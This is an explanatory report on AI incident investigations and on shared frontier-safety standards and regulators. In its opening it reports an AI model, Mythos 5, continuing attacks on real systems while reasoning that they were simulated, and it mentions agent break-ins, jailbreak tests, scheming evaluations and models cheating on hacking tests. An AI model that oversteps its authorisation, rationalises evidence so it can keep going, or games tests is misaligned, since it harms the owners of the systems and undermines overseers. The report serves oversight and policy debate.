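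Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it could see was simulated. In its September 9 assessment, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Experiments had cast doubt on the earlier explanation. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from different points in its transcript and gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual results from the incident without the events leading up to them. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that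 justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the model had no authorisation. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in the model's training.

These experiments are also a reason to be cautious about METR's findings on the agents' motives at OpenAI. METR could compare the agents' written reasoning with their actions, but could not test that reasoning by rerunning the main model.

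Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, which they could extend if both agreed. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it. These terms are much more generous than OpenAI's two days and fixed list of questions. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. On December 5, METR's front page featured its OpenAI investigation but no report on Anthropic's incidents.

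### Company, invited and statutory investigations

A company can start investigating its own incident immediately, and it has the most evidence. No outside team could have searched 481 million of Anthropic's transcripts without the company's help. But the company also decides how thoroughly to investigate and how to describe what it finds, and Anthropic's first account was too favourable to its models.

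Investigators invited by a company can challenge its account, as METR did when it showed OpenAI how much of the evidence was missing. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging future invitations affected its judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has a legal duty to investigate civil aircraft accidents, so its investigators do not need an invitation. The board decides what to examine and can demand documents and testimony. The airline must preserve the wreckage and flight recorders. The airline and the manufacturer usually help because they know the aircraft best, but the board writes the conclusions.

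The law also addresses the fear of lawsuits. Under international rules, the purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and American law bars litigants from using the board's report in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue using other evidence. METR's reports have no equivalent protection, so a developer that invites METR in may be helping to produce evidence that can be used against it in court.

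Air investigators keep some evidence private too. The board cannot publish cockpit voice recordings, but it releases transcripts of the relevant parts. OpenAI's limit on quoting its agents' reasoning had a similar effect, but OpenAI set that limit itself, whereas an airline cannot restrict what the board publishes.

A statutory investigator for AI would need expertise now found mostly at developers and a few small evaluators. It might also be slow. Air accident investigations often take a year or more, and a developer could replace a model several times in that period. Because full investigations take so long, international aviation rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days. METR published its report on OpenAI 28 days after agreeing terms, so that timetable seems feasible for basic facts about an AI incident.

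AI investigators could have an advantage over aviation investigators, who can't repeat a flight through the same storm a hundred times with one instrument changed. Anthropic could do something close to that with Mythos 5. Outside investigators could do the same only if the developer preserves the model, the test environment and the logs, and lets them use all three. Developers could promise to do this after any serious incident without waiting for a law.

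## Writing a safety standard that competitors can share

A common safety standard needs wording that companies with opposing interests would read the same way. Otherwise, developers could all promise to preserve a model after a serious incident but disagree about which incidents are serious. They could also all promise not to release a dangerous model while each used its own test for danger.

### What the wording has to settle

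The table contrasts loose and more precise wording for one risk, that a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. The precise versions are only illustrations.

| Question | Wording that invites disputes | More precise wording |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does the standard cover? | The company's frontier models | Every model that scores above a set level on a named general test, from the day staff first use it |
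| Which risks? | Severe misuse | Helping a novice make a known biological weapon |
| How do developers measure the risk? | Appropriate evaluations | A named test, run on a version without refusals, with set tools, time and computing power |
| Which result triggers which safeguard? | Strong safeguards if the risk is high | A set score, after which the company may not release the model until its safeguards pass a named attack test |
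| What do developers report? | A summary of safety work | All scores, the test conditions and any departure from the standard, within 30 days |
| How does the standard change? | Periodic review | A review every six months, or sooner if models reach the top of a test |

A standard that applied only from a model's release would miss any earlier use by the developer's own staff. According to IAPS, Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If the standard covered only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, it would be easy to check which models qualified, but the standard would miss equally capable models trained with less.

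A shared standard needs the most detail on how to measure capability. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual caps on how much computing power an agent can use during a test changes its measured capability. A company could therefore stay under a capability threshold by setting a low cap. The institute also found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a standard has to state how to score a run in which the model cheats. How METR scored such runs greatly changed its results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

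A standard can set requirements for how a company works, how its models perform in tests, or what it reports. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed a rule about working practices that would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Another such rule could require companies to have an internal audit team that checks their risk controls independently of the managers who run them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses how to set one up. Rules about working practices stay relevant when the models change, but a company can follow every procedure and still make a reckless decision.

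Rules about test results are easier to compare between companies. For example, xAI's policy allows deployment only if a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry benchmark. But xAI developed that benchmark for its own use, so the same figure would mean little at another company. The benchmark also measures how often the model refuses, and that rate could be very different if a determined attacker rephrased the questions.

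Reporting rules are probably the easiest for competitors to accept, because nobody has to change how they build models. For the same reason, they are weak on their own, since a company could accurately report that its safeguards were poor. A useful standard would probably combine all three, with a test result that triggers specific safeguards and a report that lets outsiders check both. (AEF-1, by contrast, sets terms for the evaluations themselves.)

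### What the companies' policies have in common

Companies' own safety policies already contain much of the material for a shared standard. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish policies with thresholds for severe risks, but each company could set its own. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published policies, lists six signatories that had not yet published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

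METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' policies as of December 2025 and identifies nine common elements. All 12 policies include safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and nine address when to test. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven include full elicitation during tests.

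That gap could undermine the rest of a shared standard. If one company spends weeks on elicitation and another tries a few simple prompts, the second will find it much easier to stay under the same threshold.

The policies also cover different risks. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment. Meta's thresholds cover only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and its policy treats automated AI research as a possible way to increase a model's other capabilities. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared listed cyber operations as needing more investigation, without setting a threshold. Cohere's policy deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, which are mostly different from the harms the other companies are trying to prevent.

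Even when two companies name the same risk, they may measure it against their own staff. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher *at Anthropic*. One of Google DeepMind's is the ability to do the work of any team *at Google* that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. OpenAI asks whether a model helps its researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A competitor cannot apply any of these thresholds without knowing how good the other company's researchers are. A shared version would need a common set of research tasks, with human results from several companies.

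*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' policies against 65 criteria for good risk management. The best scored 34%, the worst 8% and the median 18%. The paper's main criticism was that the policies are vague, which makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to check later whether it did what it promised. The low scores partly reflect a comparison with industries that have managed risk for decades, so they are a poor guide to how dangerous the companies are. They are better evidence that having every developer sign the same one of these policies would not be enough to create a common standard.

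### Guidance from industry and governments

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has done the most to describe what its members already do. In July 2024 it published *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which acknowledged that the science of measuring AI safety was still immature. It then began a series of technical reports on putting safety policies into practice. *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers tests for dangerous abilities involving weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards such as classifiers and the monitoring of users.

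These reports give competitors the shared vocabulary that a common standard needs, but they describe a range of practices without prescribing any. The Frontier Model Forum explains that safeguards differ partly because developers release their models in different ways. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its users in ways that a company offering the weights for download cannot. That is a good reason to allow different safeguards for the same danger. The Forum also notes that developers aim for different levels of remaining risk. A common standard would have to remove those differences, or at least set a maximum level of risk.

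Governments have begun similar work. An international network of government institutes, whose ten members include Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya, completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Such guidance could help with the measurement part of a standard, where companies most need a neutral reference.

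On October 12, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the technical practices and controls the institute considered most urgent. The paper followed up the prime minister's September commitment to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The institute was concerned that AI progress had outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially now that risks were emerging during development. It hoped to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and did not want to impose requirements.

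Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published its own early guidelines for training, which covered technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. A developer and a government institute were both working on risks that arise before release. That makes development practices a promising subject for an early common standard, particularly since most older policies focus on what customers might do with a finished model.

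### One model under two policies

The policies of OpenAI and Amazon, as METR quoted them in December 2025, show that a few words can make a big difference. Both set a threshold for models that help people without specialist expertise make biological weapons.

OpenAI's "High" threshold requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. It measures this "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Amazon's threshold requires "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

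Suppose a developer runs a trial in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the difficult steps. The figures are invented:

| What the novices can use | Share who succeed |
|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 10% |
| Tools available to the public today, including older AI models | 25% |
| Today's tools and the new model | 29% |

Neither company's threshold gives a number for how much help is too much, so suppose both would accept a limit of 10 percentage points. By OpenAI's comparison, the new model adds 19 points, so OpenAI would have to put strong safeguards in place before deployment and have appropriate security controls during development. By Amazon's comparison, the same model adds only 4 points, so Amazon's threshold would not require new safeguards.

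The moving baseline becomes a bigger problem over time. If each new model adds 4 percentage points and then counts as a public tool, five releases can raise novices' success rate from 10% to 30% without any one of them exceeding a 10-point limit. Each company could truthfully report that its model made little difference.

Amazon could read its wording more strictly. Elsewhere in its policy, it gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, and comparing the model only with search would bring its result much closer to OpenAI's. But someone at Amazon would have to choose that reading, possibly just before a launch.

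There is also a reasonable argument for comparing a model with what people can already get. If a free model that anyone can download gives the same help, restricting a new one will inconvenience legitimate biologists without stopping many attackers. The argument is much weaker when the existing tool is a competitor's chatbot that refuses dangerous requests. A fair comparison would have to use the competitor's product with its safeguards on.

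The two thresholds differ in scope as well. A model that helped someone make a pathogen but not deploy it could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's. A model that helped someone with a radiological weapon could cross Amazon's but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for research and has no threshold for them.

Wording along these lines would remove most of the difference:

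> A model crosses the threshold unless a trial shows that it raises novices' success rate on the listed steps by less than 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the increase must lie entirely below 10 points. The comparison group uses internet search but no AI model. Novices are people with a science degree but no laboratory training in biology or chemistry. The trial uses a version of the model without refusals or classifiers.

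The standard would also have to list the steps and the safeguards that follow. With a fixed comparison group, the result does not depend on what competitors have released. The confidence interval stops a company from passing by running a trial too small to detect an effect. If 10% of the comparison group and 14% of the group with the model succeed, and each group has 50 people, the interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 17 percentage points, so the model counts as crossing the threshold. With 500 people in each group, it runs from about 0 to 8, and the model stays below the threshold.

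A trial with 1,000 volunteers is expensive, but because every company would need the same comparison group, competitors could share the results from one, provided they recruited similar people. They could also agree on a cheaper test to run first, and run the full trial only for models that did well on it.

The 10-point limit would still be a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Scientists can estimate that a model adds 4 points, but that doesn't settle whether 4 points is too many. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The committee thinks such decisions must ultimately rest with the government.

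### What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic swapped tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) called it the first major exercise of its kind. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, including o3 and GPT-4o.

Neither company's models were safer on every measure. The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, narrowly ahead of o3, but they were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall. Letting a model reason before answering did not always help, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on. VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models good at resisting jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1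 were easier to misuse.

On factual questions designed to catch models making things up, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and gave more false answers. The tests were hard for all the models because they restricted tools such as web browsing. A standard that counted only false answers would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything, while one that counted only correct answers would reward guessing. The companies would have to agree on how heavily to penalize each kind of mistake before a shared score meant much.

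Grading was another difficulty. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models seemed to do worse than o3, but performed about as well once OpenAI accounted for its automated grader's mistakes. A standard with a pass mark therefore needs a way to check the grader, such as having people from both companies mark a random sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions because it knew its own models better and had not aimed for an exact comparison. It tested Claude through a public interface, though both companies had relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. One test reused hostile prompts that people had developed by attacking OpenAI's models, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well on it. Attacks developed against Claude might have reversed the ranking.

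Both companies also tested models that were already public, so the exercise could not influence the decision to release them. By the time OpenAI published its results in August, it had launched GPT-5.

The exercise still showed that competitors can run each other's tests without much technical trouble. OpenAI found the evaluations fairly straightforward to run and thought more standardisation would make them easier. It also said Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, gave extra confirmation beyond the areas it usually prioritised. This is an argument against limiting every company to the same tests. A standard could require a common core of tests and let each company add its own.

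Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that month for allegedly breaking its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. Companies that plan to test each other regularly would need an agreement that keeps access for safety tests separate from commercial disputes.

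### Tests that leak into training

Once a standard names a test, companies have a reason to train their models on its questions. They might also do so by accident when they collect training text from the web.

If answers to a test of dangerous biology leak into the training data, the model looks more dangerous than it is, so developers have a strong reason to prevent such leaks. Tests of good behaviour need the most protection, because leaked examples from a test of honesty, for instance, make the model look safer than it is.

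The usual remedy is for an outside body to keep most of the questions secret, publish a few samples and replace some questions regularly. It can also write new questions of the same difficulty and compare a model's scores on the two sets. If a model gets 95% on the old set and 75% on the new one, it has probably learned the old questions rather than the skill.

If the test questions are secret, developers cannot point out mistakes in them, so a few outside experts should review the questions. The questions may also end up in a developer's logs if the test runs on its own servers. The standard would have to forbid the developer from keeping them or using them in training, and an evaluator with access inside the company could check that it complied.

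### Standards that go out of date

A test can become useless within a year or two if every new model gets nearly full marks. Anthropic surveyed its employees in place of autonomy tests that had become too easy for Opus 4.6.

One remedy is to put the threshold and the tests in separate documents. The threshold, such as a limit on how much a model may help a novice, could stay the same for years. A technical annex would list the current tests, and its editors could replace one without reopening the agreement. They could start work on a replacement when the best model's score passes, say, 80%, rather than improvising after it reaches 100%. Running both tests for a while would show whether the new one was easier.

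A standard can also require companies to keep up with the field without naming particular tests. A sample safety framework from METR (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice, which calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework and defines this as going beyond best practice. This wording doesn't go out of date, but two competitors can easily disagree about what the state of the art is. The requirement therefore works better as a duty to improve on a list of minimum tests than as a replacement for the list.

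### The lowest common denominator

If every company has to agree, the one that wants the weakest standard has the most influence over it. The result could be a standard made up only of the elements shared by all 12 policies in METR's comparison. It would include safeguards for deployed models, accountability and updates, but no capability thresholds, rules on securing model weights or conditions for stopping.

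A shared standard would be better if it started from the best existing version of each element. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already used by one of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Because at least one company has already adopted each practice, its competitors would struggle to argue that it was impossible, though some practices may suit one kind of business better than another.

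A standard also needs protection from being weakened later. In an August 2026 blueprint for federal regulation, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that safety standards never fall below a level already set. Taken literally, that could preserve a requirement that proved useless. A more flexible rule would let companies replace a requirement with one that outside reviewers judged at least as protective. ARI also wants any federal framework to ensure that developers do not set the standards alone, which would keep the least willing company from having a veto.

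### Rules that reward not looking

Most thresholds take effect when a developer finds that its model is dangerous. A developer that tests carefully may therefore have to delay a launch and pay for new safeguards, while a careless one finds nothing and launches on schedule. A strict standard could make this worse by placing heavier requirements on developers that find a danger.

The most direct remedy is to make the developer show that the model is below the threshold. Google DeepMind took this approach in an illustrative threshold for misalignment. A model reaches it if its abilities mean "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Under this wording, a developer gains nothing from a weak test, because it rules out very little. The standard would still have to define an adequate test, including how much effort evaluators must at least make to elicit the model's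 abilities. Otherwise a company could call almost anything evidence of safety, or an overcautious reviewer could hold back a harmless model indefinitely.

Incident reports create the same incentive. If a standard ranked companies by their number of incidents, Anthropic would have looked better if its staff had never found the transcripts of its fourth break-in. Companies should therefore report how many transcripts they searched and how, as well as what they found. A standard could also set lighter penalties for incidents that a company finds and reports promptly than for those that an outsider discovers, though the company would still have to fix the cause.

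## Who should set and run the standard

Whoever runs a common standard chooses the tests, decides how much risk is acceptable and replaces rules that go out of date. Developers who did this themselves could write rules that their own models already meet. A government agency would have less reason to do that, but might not have enough people who understand the models. In 2026 the heads of the leading developers proposed several plans, which differ most in how much power they give the government.

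### The proposals of 2026

In June, Google proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization. On July 14, Hassabis called for a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokerage firms, as an alternative to a new federal agency. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traces the industry's later plans to this proposal. Developers would submit models for a review of up to 30 days before release, about as long as the European code's 20 business days. The review would be voluntary, so a company could skip it for the model it was most worried about.

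In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei proposed a stronger regulator, like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He called for mandatory outside testing of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, with protections against political favouritism. A government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government would run the tests.

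In July, Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States. On September 23, he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and he called for national and international standards, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already planning their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed the collaboration on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

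The companies had first wanted to share the job with the government. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

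The table compares four of the plans. None is a finished design, so some entries are inferences from the model that the plan follows.

| | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's aviation-style regulator | Altman's forum | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | A US-led body outside the government | The government | Participating countries, led by the US | A body that three developers are setting up |
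| Who pays? | Developers, if it copies FINRA | Taxpayers or developers | Probably governments | Probably its members |
| Who tests? | The body, or testers it chooses | An agency or licensed private testers | Each country's own testers, most likely | Outside testers; SAFA itself may also test |
| Can it block a release? | No, while review is voluntary | Yes, for four kinds of risk | Only through its members' laws | The founders have not set out any such power |
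| Does it reach foreign models? | Only if their developers volunteer | Yes, if the developer offers them in the US | Yes, in countries that take part | Only if their developers join |
| Does it reach open-weight models? | Only if their developers volunteer | Yes, before an American developer publishes them | Depends on what countries agree | Probably not in the first round |

SAFA's planned work overlaps with much of what evaluators have been asking for. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn developers' voluntary promises into specific practices and set qualifications for auditors. Its working group had not decided whether SAFA should also run tests, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does. According to 李, some members doubted that the center had the resources for increasingly complex tests.

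The group also expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations. SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks SAFA would write. Three companies would therefore have a large say in when their competitors' models needed evaluating.

The choice of leaders could also create conflicts of interest. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, although the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. If Barnes accepted while still running METR, she would be advising a body that decides who is qualified to do METR's work.

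No launch was publicly known by early December 2026, and the late-September reports were still the most detailed account of the plan. SAFA's budget, membership rules and powers remained unsettled.

### Amodei's two essays on pacing

During the SAFA talks, Amodei was coming to favour much stricter government control. Deliberately slowing down already had support inside the companies. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the lack of a slowdown to competition. All the companies might be safer if they slowed down together,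 but any company that did so alone would fall behind.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for acting in September. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attackers had behaved like a fanatically devoted group. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not want to halt training.

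He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team continuing, employee-like access.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

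A company can take only the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. The other two steps depend on the first, because the companies would need a way to check on each other.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned these ideas into an outline for American legislation at the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

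1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risk whenever it starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally. It discloses serious incidents and shares sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test every frontier model. The government can block releases, and it can also block training and internal use.
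3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company must give them "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For example, a company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle goes well beyond Amodei's June proposal, which would have let the government block a model's deployment but not its training. The change makes sense because the summer's worst incidents happened during development. It would also give officials power over work the public never sees, so Amodei wants a defined administrative process instead of "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

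Embedding evaluators was once a voluntary promise and is now a legal duty, and several of the other principles would be hard to enforce without it. For example, Anthropic says it now observes a 14-day waiting period before using a new model for research into making future models more capable. Outsiders can't tell whether an engineer used the model on day three, but embedded evaluators with access to usage records could.

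The fifth principle is the hardest to turn into a rule, because enforcing a speed limit requires a reliable way to measure speed. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration on benchmarks ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions. A company accused of going too fast could choose the assumptions that put it within the limit. A law could more easily limit something countable, such as the number of days between finishing a model and using it for research.

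Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says following it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points but considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

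### What FINRA's record says about self-regulation

The main arguments for letting the industry run its own standard are speed and expertise. The White House order stalled, and Amodei wrote in June that early government action was at least a year behind the technology. SAFA's founders could agree on a new test in weeks. They also employ many of the people who know how to train and test a frontier model, and they can pay for the work.

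FINRA shows that a private regulator can operate on a large scale. It writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, examines them, and can fine or expel them. Industry fees pay for most of this work. FINRA has sometimes been tough on well-known members. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty at the time.

FINRA's record also includes serious failures. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq stock market and was supposed to police the dealers who traded on it. In the early 1990s, many of those dealers kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide, at investors' expense. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversaw the association, censured it for failing to enforce its rules and found that the dealers had too much influence over it.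 The association had to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

FINRA and its predecessor also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without discovering his fraud. FINRA had no authority over the investment advice business where the fraud took place, but a review it commissioned found in 2009 that its examiners had missed facts worth investigating. The same review found that at least five sources had given credible warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a separate fraud of about $7 billion. The SEC also missed both frauds for years, so putting the government in charge would not by itself have solved the problem.

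The companies' plan for SAFA leaves out most of what gives FINRA its power. By law, nearly every American brokerage firm that deals with the public must belong to FINRA. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its penalties. A broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop doing business with the public, but a developer that SAFA expelled could still release new models.

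SAFA would also be much smaller than FINRA. FINRA can lose any one member with little effect, but if one of SAFA's three founders threatened to leave over a strict rule, the other two would have to take the threat seriously. Independent directors and a fixed levy would help, but they would not stop a founder from leaving.

Nuclear power is a better precedent for a small industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants, and every US nuclear operator joined. They knew that another accident anywhere could threaten all of them. AI developers may feel the same after the summer of 2026, but the utilities also had a government regulator that could shut down a plant.

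Smaller companies have a different worry, that a standard could keep them out of the market. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear this, especially for developers of open models. A $1 million audit would be trivial for Anthropic but a serious expense for a start-up. The existing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, offers them little reassurance. Just Security notes that it has no start-ups or smaller companies as members, and that SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, is not a member either.

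Small companies should not be exempt, because their models can also be dangerous. A fairer scheme would apply the same thresholds to every developer, charge fees in proportion to revenue, and give smaller developers and outside experts votes on the rules. It would also publish the reasons for rejecting a model, so that a company could challenge a test that its competitors had designed to fail it.

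### The limits of the aviation model

Aviation regulators have legal powers that a voluntary body lacks. The FAA has to approve a new aircraft design before an airline can carry passengers in it, and can later ground every aircraft of that design. But the agency has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the checking on its behalf.

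The Boeing 737 MAX crashes exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after a flight control system pushed their noses down, and 346 people died. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the system from the FAA, and that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency had conflicts of interest. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests would face the same problem, with even less expertise than the FAA. To avoid it, the regulator would need its own staff or independent evaluators inside the companies.

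Aviation approval is also slow, commonly taking five years or more for a new type of airliner, which then stays in service for decades. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so an AI agency would have to reach decisions in weeks, perhaps by approving a company's procedures in advance and testing each model only for new dangers.

Licensed private testers could supply some of the testing capacity. But if developers chose and paid them, the testers might compete by being lenient. Credit rating agencies did something like this before the 2008 financial crisis. The SEC recognised them, the banks that sold mortgage securities paid them, and they gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. A regulator could avoid the problem by assigning a tester to each model and setting the fee itself.

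FINRA and the FAA are poor guides to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download. The FAA can ground a plane anywhere in the United States, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A regulator would have to act before publication, and an American regulator has no power over a company that publishes its weights in China. Altman's forum and Amodei's third step are both attempts to address this through diplomacy. Stanton reports that Amodei would also restrict China's access to chips and data centres, and protect American companies' weights and research secrets, to preserve enough of a lead for safety rules to be practical.

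### Karpf's objection and the reply

Some critics think the heads of AI companies should not be designing these rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

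Karpf also attacks the comparison with banking, where supervisors have the government and its heavy fines behind them. He expects embedded evaluators without that backing to end up like Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. He also doubts that individual evaluators can stay independent. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so he expects an evaluator who sits beside its staff, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much to apply for one eventually.

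Karpf's most serious charge is that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. This was already hard to reconcile with Amodei's earlier writing. In June he had called for a government power to block models, and his September essay asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. In November, though not answering Karpf directly, he plainly rejected the position, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company's defection could endanger the public.

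The claim that the proposals all favour Anthropic is only partly convincing. A rule that makes competitors do what Anthropic already does, such as hosting embedded evaluators, burdens Anthropic the least. But a government that could stop Anthropic's next training run would threaten its business. Anthropic has also helped to plan SAFA, which would have no government oversight, so people have reason to watch which of the two approaches it funds and lobbies for.

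Pay is a smaller problem than Karpf suggests, at least at METR. The $71 million METR raised in six months could pay all of its roughly 35 employees $400,000 a year for about five years, if it spent the money on nothing else. But METR could not match the eight-figure offers that go to top engineers. Evaluators could partly remedy the revolving door by copying banking, where federal law makes senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have examined.

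Karpf's best point is about who writes the rules, and he cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who thinks the agency could already do more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Instead of starting from a developer's draft, legislators can ask Amodei what is technically possible and ask people who don't work for a developer what the public should accept.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

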